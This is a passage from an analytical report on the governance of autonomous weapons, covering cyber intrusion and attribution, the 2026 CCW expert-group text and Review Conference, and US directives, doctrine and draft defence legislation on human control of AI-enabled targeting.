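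Actions that put a government at a disadvantage are more convincing evidence that it was hacked. If a government would ground all its remaining munitions 80 per cent of the time after a hack, but only 10 per cent of the time after an attack it had ordered, then grounding them raises the estimated probability of a hack from 20 to 67 per cent. But the hacker might have wanted the munitions grounded, particularly if the hacker works for a third country that hopes to weaken one side or start a war between the two.

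The munition's owner may not know what happened either. Several of GAO's test teams could copy, change or delete data, so a weapon's records might be false. In other cases the records showed the intrusion, but the operators never read them. A force could keep a second copy of every order where it can't be changed from the weapon's network, and agree in peacetime on how it would show those records to a neighbour. It would be reluctant to share the records if they revealed how its weapons choose targets.

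A hack doesn't automatically excuse the weapon's owner. If a programme left 19 of 20 known vulnerabilities unfixed, its officials could hardly claim to be surprised by an intrusion.

### How much the defences help

Using two separate software products limits how many munitions a single intrusion or accidental defect can affect. It helps less against an enemy who has compromised both products, because that enemy can trigger both compromises on the same day, whereas two accidental defects are unlikely to appear together. If both products contain the same open-source component, a single compromise or defect in that component may affect both.

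According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 includes the principle "Default to Enterprise Reuse" and directs departments to share custom code, with exemptions for some classified and military software. Sharing lets more people examine each program and lets one repair protect many weapons, but one overlooked flaw can also expose them all. Reuse seems sensible for well-tested functions such as encryption, while a force has more reason to pay for a second version of target-recognition software.

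Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the same instruction requires developers to record which AI models and significant datasets they used to create or test software. If someone discovers that an enemy altered a set of training pictures, officials can use this record to find out which weapons depend on it, although the record doesn't reveal the alteration itself. The instruction also bars developers from putting non-public code into outside AI tools, which should make the code harder for an enemy to study.

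Signed updates protect software from tampering on its way to the munition. The supplier adds a digital signature to each update, and the munition installs the update only if the signature is valid and the code hasn't changed since it was signed. This doesn't help if an intruder was already inside the supplier's network, because the supplier will then sign the malware with the rest of the update.

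Patches also take a long time to test. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. One American weapon programme told GAO in 2018 that it was supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing one could take months. A rushed patch might make a munition attack the wrong vehicle, but the known flaw stays open while testing continues. Until the patch is ready, the force can disconnect the affected part or keep the munitions on the ground.

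A separate stop channel reduces the number of munitions that operators cannot recall. If jamming independently blocks each of two channels for 40 per cent of munitions, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent lose both, compared with 40 per cent out of reach when there is only one channel. Two radios that use neighbouring frequencies or the same antenna would give much less protection. The second channel also gives an intruder another way in, so it should carry only stop orders.

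A human check is useful only if the person has information the attacker hasn't tampered with. A scout who can see the valley and talks to the officer over a separate radio can reveal that the officer's screen is wrong, but a second screen on the same network adds nothing. No force has a scout for every munition, so it would probably do better to use this check once, when the officer approves the search area for all hundred munitions, than to spread scouts across individual dives.

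Exercises can show whether the check works. Testers could put a false launcher on the officer's screen, with no live weapons connected, and time how long the officer takes to question it. They should do this unannounced, on an ordinary day, because officers who know a cyber exercise is under way will be more suspicious than usual.

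## International rules on human control

No treaty requires armed forces to hold exercises like these. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the CCW, where any one of the 128 member states can block a decision. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on what such rules might contain. When the member states met in November, they could not agree that the rules should be binding.

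### What the expert group adopted

The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. On the last afternoon, 4 September, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting finish after its deadline. Delegates adopted the report that night.

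In den Bosch summarised it the following week for the committee preparing the November conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that session, lists five parts: a definition, the existing law and related prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The UN makes these transcripts with speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so they are more reliable for what states agreed than for the exact words.

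The definition depends on what a weapon can do. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, the chair stated for the record, before delegates adopted the report, that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A state therefore can't exempt a munition by saying it was built mainly for reconnaissance. The invented force's munition would count even when the data link works and the officer watches every dive.

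The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined. An order to attack any launcher in the valley does not qualify. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction. The rules are less clear about a munition that could search for targets on its own but is fired at a launcher the officer picked. Since the chair said that the whole definition depends on capability, the munition probably still falls under it, but a state could argue otherwise.

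The prohibitions add little to existing law. The three main ones in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 barred weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and attacks on civilians. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that each "must" in the text reflects a state's existing obligations. Neither the December draft nor the September text bans weapons that target people, although the ICRC proposed wording for such a ban in August. The ICRC still considered the July draft of the report strong enough to start negotiations.

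### Why the order of the words changed

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted text refers to "control and human judgment", which people can exercise directly or indirectly. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week, shows why delegates spent hours on this change in wording.

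Israel had objected that "human judgment and control" could suggest that humans control a weapon continuously while it operates. It argued that people can also exercise judgment by designing the system, setting its limits, planning the mission and activating the system. Britain supported the change because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force may need. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked for the word "human" to apply to both nouns.

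A proposal that people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation would have mattered more than the word order. Singapore said this was impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The proposal might also have ruled out the system in the earlier abort trial. The officer needed nine seconds to stop a dive that took eight, so the force could not have met the requirement during a dive. The force can still exercise indirect control just by choosing the search area and the hours.

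The ICRC told delegates that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. But it insisted that states take all the practical measures in the draft, which included limits on area and duration and a way to deactivate the weapon. Canada did not think states were obliged to take all of them. If a commander sent a munition that could not be deactivated after launch to search a small area for ten minutes, the tight limits might be enough on Canada's reading. The ICRC would also require a way to deactivate it.

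Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural". That criticism seems fair, because the adopted wording sets no limit on how far a decision can be from the attack and still count as control.

### What disappeared from the December draft

The wording of the report kept changing until the last night. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists drafts from 7 July and 3 September before the final version. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The table compares the December draft with the final version, as the chair and the delegates described it.

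| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures | The chair removed the clause on 3 September |
| A weapon that changes its own mission | It may not make significant changes without human intervention | France listed this limit as missing |
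| Modified weapons | States review any change that significantly affects targeting or effects | France and the United States want more discussion |
| Testing | Tests with realistic simulations, plus training, so that people understand the weapon | People must be able to understand its use and effects; the technical details of tests remain open |
| Accountability | Training, understandable interfaces and internal investigation of incidents | States agreed on measures, but France wants more on how to apply them |

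According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, In den Bosch explained why he had deleted the manufacturing clause. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Armenia regretted that the text did not cover transfers, including the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the buyer.

The change to the testing clause could matter a good deal, though it looks small. The December draft would have required states to ensure that people understood a weapon. The chair thought understanding was hard to ensure, so he required only that people *can* understand it. Suppose the engineers describe the camouflage-netting fault on page 212 of the munition's manual and the officer never reads that far. The officer can now understand the fault but doesn't know about it, so the munition still dives on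 the hay lorry. A state that took the clause seriously would also train the officer.

The limit on self-modification seems to have been removed in the last few hours, since Turkey was still commenting that afternoon on a paragraph about mission parameters. Without it, the text does not specifically prohibit a munition from widening its own search area in flight. The broader requirement that a user can anticipate the effects would still rule out some such changes.

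Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* lists the United States among the governments that wanted more flexibility, including over how people exercise judgment. Delegates can bring the dropped clauses back in later talks. France wants to restore several of them, and the United States said the group had run out of time on the review of modified weapons.

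### One weapon, a network or both sides

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS treats a "functionally integrated combination" of parts as one weapon system if together they can find, choose and attack a target on their own. Suppose the invented force's nomination tool sent coordinates straight to a munition that flew to them. The definition would cover the combination, even though neither part would do the whole job alone.

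If the officer has to approve each proposal first, a human intervenes and the combination falls outside the definition. The definition sets no standard for how carefully the officer must look, so 18 seconds per picture would be enough. This is a large gap, because such an approval may be worth little. The September version's emphasis on capability could narrow it. If the software can also send proposals directly and the force has merely switched that function off, the combination is arguably still capable of attacking by itself. Decision-support software with no such connection falls outside the definition in both versions.

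It is harder to say whether the hundred munitions are one system or a hundred, because they share software and a data link, and the word "functionally" does not settle the question. Under the December draft, states are to limit the number of attacks a system can make by itself. If the limit were ten, the munitions would comply as a hundred separate systems, because each can attack only once. If they counted as one system, only ten could attack before a person had to decide again.

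The December draft also does not explicitly require a force to test its separate systems together. Its clause on realistic simulations could cover the air-defence battery that mistakes returning munitions for enemy drones, but a state could also simulate each weapon alone. Opposing forces' systems do not form an integrated combination, so the definition does not cover the risk that they trigger each other.

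### The Review Conference

The member states met from 16 November until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners wanted the negotiations completed quickly, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate.

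Support had grown during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. By the end of the conference, the campaign counted more than 95 states supporting a treaty, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. But the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and any one of them could have blocked it.

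The compromise gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument about how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". In 2028 the group is to recommend a legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The choice of verb doesn't change what the group can draft, but a government that has agreed only to "develop" an instrument can more easily refuse a treaty in 2028.

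Procedural disputes also stopped the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules on weapons such as mines. That is a poor sign for any new protocol that depends on later conferences to check compliance.

### What the governments want

**Russia** told the September planning meeting that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It called human control important but wants each state to decide what form that takes. It also expects the weapons to reduce harm to civilians.

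**The United States** prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters. It praised the experts' definition and their work on human judgment, and asked for a multi-year mandate with small groups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law.

**China** said little, but it supports developing rules within the CCW and wanted a next mandate that every member could accept. The reports on the November conference don't list it among the opponents of a treaty, but it did not call for one in its September statement.

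**Turkey** opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. In its statement on 4 September, it also rejected any reading of the text that would require constant direct control or oblige states to share source code or training data.

**Treaty supporters** disagree about how much a treaty must contain. Austria argued that another mandate only to hold discussions would resolve nothing, and warned that many national approaches could undermine the law. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding and political commitments. Panama, irritated, suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself.

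**The ICRC** regretted the outcome in a statement that Anews carried. It repeated its call for two bans and a set of limits.

The central disagreement is whether existing law is enough. The September debate supports those who want more precise rules, since governments that all accept the law of war could not agree on whether a user must be able to stop a weapon. But a binding protocol with the September wording would not settle that question, because the phrase "directly or indirectly" allows both answers, so supporters need clearer wording as well as a treaty.

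### The General Assembly resolution

In October 2026 the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved a resolution backed by 163 states. According to the ICRC, it calls for states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions are not binding, and voting for one is much easier than accepting limits on a particular weapon.

The number still matters because at least 35 of the 163 states have no vote in the CCW, which has 128 members. The Assembly can also decide by majority, which is why Stop Killer Robots named it before the conference as a possible place to negotiate if the CCW failed.

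The UN General Assembly has also taken a wider view of the danger than the Geneva group, which concentrates on the law of war. The Assembly's earlier resolution 80/57 mentions the escalation of conflicts and the spread of weapons to unauthorised recipients. The Geneva group could address a false alarm between two armies at peace only under its "other possible measures".

### What each option would ask of a commander

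Suppose a commander wants to send the hundred munitions to search a valley for rocket launchers. The options below would restrict that decision to different degrees, or not at all.

| Option | What the commander must do | How others could check | Does it reach interactions between states' systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding CCW protocol | Anticipate and limit the effects, and observe any stricter limits states add | National reports, records of attacks, and inspections if states accept them | Only if states add a rule on automatic responses |
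| Treaty outside the CCW | Possibly obey stricter limits, if the commander's state has joined | The same, but only among members | The same, and only if both opponents join |
| Political declaration | Follow national policy that reflects the declaration | Voluntary reports and questions from other governments | It can encourage restraint but not require it |
| Statement on nuclear use | Nothing for these munitions; a human decides on any nuclear attack | Very little | Only at the step to nuclear use |
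| Incident channel | Report a malfunction quickly and keep the records | Practice calls and exchanges of records | Yes, once something has gone wrong |

A protocol based on the September text would let the commander send the munitions without anyone approving each dive, but the commander would have to know enough about the valley and the software to anticipate the effects. If states added the ICRC's limits, the munitions could target the launchers, but not their crews or a civilian lorry that troops were borrowing.

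Even then, two armies could obey the protocol and still fight a war that neither had ordered. In the earlier model's runaway exchange, every attack might hit a lawful target in an empty desert. A protocol could address this by requiring a person to order any counterattack, but the December draft contains no such rule. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it, so a government could let the CCW adopt one and then stay out.

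A treaty outside the CCW could include a ban on targeting people without waiting for Russia or the United States to agree. States took this route with anti-personnel mines in 1997. India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and so did South Africa, which wants binding negotiations inside the CCW. Their concern is reasonable, because if the force's state joins and its enemy's does not, only the force's commander has to keep a person in charge of counterattacks. That restraint may still end an exchange, as the earlier calculation showed, but the force may suffer more attacks than it makes.

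Political declarations are quicker to agree than treaties. The United States launched one on military AI in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should, among other things, train their personnel and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. It changes what commanders do only if their governments turn it into orders, a limitation it shares with treaties.

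### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement matters because the two governments agree on little else about military AI, but it is not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. If software detected an apparent attack, estimated its size and recommended a response, and a president with six minutes left approved the recommendation, a human would still have made the decision. Petrov's doubts in 1983 were useful because he had his own reason to distrust the warning. The statement does not require anyone to have such a reason.

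Governments could also disagree about when the decision happens. A leader might order a system to retaliate automatically if the capital is destroyed. One government could call that order a human decision, while another could say that the machine decides later. The dispute resembles the one in Geneva over direct and indirect control, but with far worse consequences. Inspections could hardly settle it, because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its command system.

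### Incident channels

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel is the only option here that directly addresses encounters between two states' systems, and neither government has to accept a definition of autonomy to use it.

If machines exchange attacks every two seconds, the fighting may be over before anyone can use the telephone channel. The channel is more useful afterwards, when leaders decide whether to bomb the base a munition came from. In the 2018 exchange between Israel and Syria, people made those decisions, so there was time for a message.

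The officer's message also has to reach the leaders in time. Suppose one of the force's munitions crosses the border and the officer's report passes through four headquarters, each of which takes ten minutes to check it. The neighbouring government hears after 40 minutes. If it decides to retaliate within 30, the message arrives too late to affect the decision. A state that wants the channel to work should let the officer's first report go straight to the people who run the channel, even though some of those reports will be wrong.

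India suggested using the expert group to discuss how states apply the agreed elements at home, which would fit with the American proposal for exchanges. These discussions could help each side interpret a report later. An enemy might also learn from them which behaviour to exploit, so governments will probably share their procedures and keep the software secret.

### Verifying compliance

Weapons inspectors usually count or measure things, but they can learn little about human control by counting munitions. A munition that needs human approval to attack one day may attack without it the next if someone changes a setting.

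Inspectors could examine the software. If five of the hundred munitions carried a prohibited version, checking ten at random would give inspectors about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checking all hundred would find all five, but the force could install a different version after the inspectors left. States that share Turkey's position on source code would not allow such inspections.

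Outside observers can detect a lack of human control only in extreme cases. If forty vehicles blow up across a valley within ten seconds, one officer cannot have examined each of them. But satellite images would not show whether anyone approved the same strikes if they were spread over an afternoon.

The December draft relies on states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. They can exchange information about their reviews if they wish. France said the adopted text includes "verification measures", which may refer to the same national reviews. These reviews might find an honest mistake, but a government hiding a violation would not report itself.

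Records of individual attacks are more promising. Before each mission, a force could calculate a digital fingerprint of its orders and software settings and send it to a neutral body. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but any later change to the records would produce a different fingerprint. After an incident, the government would disclose the relevant order, and its neighbour could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

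Suppose the neighbour initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an attack was a malfunction. Suppose also that a government could produce a matching order forbidding the attack after 90 per cent of real malfunctions, but after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks. Seeing such an order should raise the neighbour's estimate to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 82 per cent. The 5 per cent accounts for the possibility that a government planning an attack could prepare a false order in advance and give the real one by voice.

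## National rules, legislation and contracts

A government can make its own forces keep such records without waiting for a treaty, by issuing an internal order, passing a law, or buying software under a contract that limits how the forces use it. American officials and legislators have argued over all three, and a lot of money depends on the outcome. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative alone, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

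### Directive 3000.09 from 2012 to 2023

The first version of Directive 3000.09 is dated 21 November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported a week later. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without congressional approval.

Nobody has formally defined its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where a force uses the weapon. An engineer therefore can't look up how many munitions one officer may supervise, and senior officials have to judge that when they review a particular weapon.

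The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. The Department of Defense quoted an official who called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The Arms Control Association found the two versions remarkably similar at first, but a closer reading showed significant differences, including the addition of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft experiments described earlier and was then a Pentagon official, told reporters about a new working group. Breaking Defense reported that the group would gather information for the senior reviewers and that the approval requirements would stay the same.

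As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the directive's senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to require it, or officials had granted waivers instead of conducting reviews, as both versions of the directive allow.

The directive applies to one weapon system at a time, and its categories work badly for weapons that search for targets in groups. Tan gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives. In 20 minutes at 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could travel 13 kilometres, so it could be anywhere within a circle of about 560 square kilometres. It is unclear whether the swarm may then look for single tanks that supposedly came from the formation. If it did, software would decide which tanks had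 belonged to the formation the officer selected.

### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so nobody outside the government can say what changed, if anything. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline. It approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days.

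In the memorandum, the White House requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly reviews should help officials respond to faults that troops discover in combat, but they also give officials a regular chance to loosen the rules.

AI systems must also be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The invented force could meet that definition without anyone approving a dive. If the officer sees the first munition hit a hay lorry and stops the other 99, that counts as monitoring an outcome and taking corrective action, which would be valuable but too late to protect the lorry's driver.

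CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a single weapon system. Tan, more modestly, asks that the update explain where AI agents that plan and carry out tasks with several steps fit into the existing categories. Under the CSIS proposal, officials would review the invented force's nomination tool, data link and munitions together, and would have a good chance of noticing that the tool and the munitions run the same recognition software.

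The difficulty is how often officials would have to repeat the review. Suppose the tool, the link, the munitions and the battery each get one substantial software change a year. Four separate reviews could each cover one part. If officials treated everything as one system, each change could reopen the review of the whole force, and if a full review took three months, four of them would fill the year. A sensible compromise would be to review only the changed part and its connections.

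A commentary in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI mandate*, argues for hardcoding human control instead of refining definitions. For the munitions, this could mean software that prevents a dive without the officer's order, a requirement that nobody could turn off by changing a setting. This would satisfy supporters of human approval for every attack, but it would make the munitions useless whenever the enemy jammed the link.

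NSPM-11 could raise or lower the risk of common-cause failure. Agencies are to share AI technologies across several missions where possible, so one faulty model could end up in many more systems. But they are also to buy from diverse suppliers and avoid depending on a single vendor. The published text does not require agencies to count how many weapons rely on the same model, and an assessor would need that number to decide whether the sharing had gone too far.

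### Who enforces the Pentagon's rules

NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so enforcement depends on officials inside the departments. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how the Pentagon was managing a related set of rules, the six tenets of "responsible AI" in a 2021 memo, which include testing and real-time monitoring. The director of the GAO review said the department had signalled that people should implement the memo, but that it was not a department instruction.

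GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

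GAO's survey shows that the problem exists but gives little indication of how common it is. It covered only ten of the more than 300 projects under way, and some were at an early stage. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. With 300 projects, that is 100 per person, compared with 30 if every post were filled. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the other posts while the office was restructuring.

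A council that brings together the department's components on responsible AI also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting its duties or how often it should meet. Officials from four components told GAO that more collaboration might have eased problems they had during the gap. Such a council could help with risks from interacting systems. The office that owns the invented force's battery needs a regular way to learn that another office has bought a hundred munitions that look like enemy drones, and the council would be an obvious place to hear it.

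### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine tells staff across the armed forces how to choose what to attack. It therefore covers the people and software that propose targets, which Directive 3000.09 does not. Bloomberg reviewed the version that the Pentagon approved in April, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the report, a new chapter on the future describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future war and the advances of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

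The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The reply describes the present, so it can be true alongside the chapter's statement about the future. The Pentagon didn't specify which decisions count as critical. Its claim about targets can be true only if it excludes guns like Phalanx, which can select and fire at a missile without approval. Presumably the Pentagon doesn't count them as AI.

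Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens to the targets nobody has time to check. In the invented force, the nomination tool proposes 100 targets an hour and the officer can properly check 30. The other 70 wait if the officer must approve each target, but go ahead if the software acts unless the officer objects. Only 28 per cent of the tool's proposals are correct, so under monitoring the force would act on about 50 wrong ones every hour. An officer who approved everything without looking would do as badly or worse, so requiring approval helps only if the force is willing to let targets wait.

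The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines". Neither the doctrine nor NSPM-11 supplies them, and NSPM-11 has no list of decisions that a person must make. The published part of American policy thus includes plans for software to do more, but acknowledges that the rules for it still have to be written.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether anybody does. The doctrine is not classified, but its latest public edition dates from 2018. The chapter is also only a forecast, and armed forces often fail to build what their planners expect. But on the day Bloomberg asked about it, the Pentagon announced "an interoperable network of AI agents" for battle management and targeting, so there is already a programme for part of the forecast. The department's chief AI officer said human judgment would remain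 at the centre of every targeting decision.

### Who would answer for the combination

Two reorganisations in 2026 could make someone responsible for systems that different offices bought. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). If that post covered both the munitions and the weapons that shoot down drones, one official would at least see both purchases.

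Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command would be led by a four-star officer and would build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed something similar in June, with responsibility for joint training, doctrine and interoperability (the ability of separate systems to work together). A commander responsible for interoperability would be the natural person to ask whether the battery recognises the munitions.

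The Pentagon's own description is less encouraging. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission of building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement doesn't mention testing systems together. People judged by the number of drones they deliver have little reason to delay connecting systems because of a fault that may never appear.

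Responsibility could split again in wartime. Under the Senate proposal, the new command's systems would operate through the existing combatant commands, such as the one that ran the campaign against Iran. The new commander might supply the munitions while another commander decided to fly them past an Army battery. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, separate headquarters under Central Command ran the air and land campaigns, and neither seemed fully aware of what the other was doing.

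The plan is to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether Congress would provide it in the coming defence act. The Pentagon memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate existing powers to the command. A later secretary could take those powers back, and the delegated powers might not include the power to overrule an armed service that wanted to connect its equipment.

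### The proposals in Congress

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces. A rule in the act would be harder to remove than a directive, since the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone. In June 2026 the armed services committees of both chambers approved drafts of the 2027 act with provisions on military AI.

The Senate committee's provisions mostly follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Republican majority accepted the provisions into the draft. The committee also took large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, reported that Kelly's provision is meant to keep humans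 in authority over lethal force.

The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate judgment and adds requirements that an engineer could use. Operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene or shut it down. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also put the directive's senior review into law.

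The requirement to keep records is harder to meet than it sounds, because a munition destroys its own memory when it attacks. Suppose the record of one dive, with a few pictures and scores, comes to one megabyte, and the data link carries one megabit a second. Sending the record takes eight seconds, which is as long as the dive, so a single munition on a test range finishes just in time. If two munitions dive together and share the link, each needs 16 seconds, so both hit something before their records are sent. Every munition would have passed its own test, but the force would break the rule whenever several attacked at once. The engineers could send smaller records, or start sending before the dive.

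The requirement for intervention has a similar weakness. As Liang describes it, the draft requires a method of stopping the weapon but sets no time limit for it to work. The officer in the earlier trial had such a method, but the command arrived a second after the munition hit the crane. A fail-safe for manual control also does not help control the 40 munitions that lose their link to jamming, unless lawmakers accept automatic rules such as holding fire.

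A proposed repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses is more useful for interacting systems. If a battery fires on one in fifty of the friendly drones it mistakes for enemies, a force that studies only shootdowns will have one case to learn from instead of fifty. American forces had seen their identification system perform badly in exercises before they went into Iraq in 2003. The repository would catch faults in combinations of systems only if each entry recorded which other systems were connected and which software they were running.

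The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This would greatly increase the office's workload, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also wanted to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that out, so a president could still approve a strike planned entirely by software.

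The House committee's draft is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Its distinctive provision would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for a range of AI software, covering tools that help with operational planning, target development, the choice of weapon or recommendations to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, who called it a "big change". He said that planning normally brings together people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its plan.

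William Bender, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that such systems need oversight from Congress, but worried that restrictions might not be loosened quickly enough as the software improves. His concern applies more to the Senate's detailed list than to Pentagon guidelines, because Congress would have to amend an outdated law, while the Pentagon could revise its guidelines itself.

In the invented force, the House provision would cover the nomination tool, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out even though every munition may depend on it. The guidelines might also have helped before Minab if they had required someone to record that Maven wasn't checking whether old intelligence was still correct. But the House draft doesn't settle what the guidelines must contain. An act that combined the House's coverage of planning software with the Senate's requirements would do more than either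 draft.

Neither had become law by early December 2026, and no final text had appeared, so it is too early to say which provisions will survive. Negotiators were still working on the act when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, and Senator Tim Kaine expected the act to "get resolved at the same time" as the dispute over defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That dispute involves much larger interests than the wording on autonomy. Outside groups had tried to keep attention on the subject, including the Center for American Progress, a liberal research organisation, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

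The elections of 3 November made an eventual law more likely. Democrats won both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee in the Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the present Congress drops his provisions, he will be well placed to reintroduce them, although the president could veto them.

### Limits set by suppliers

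A company can also prohibit certain uses of its software. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

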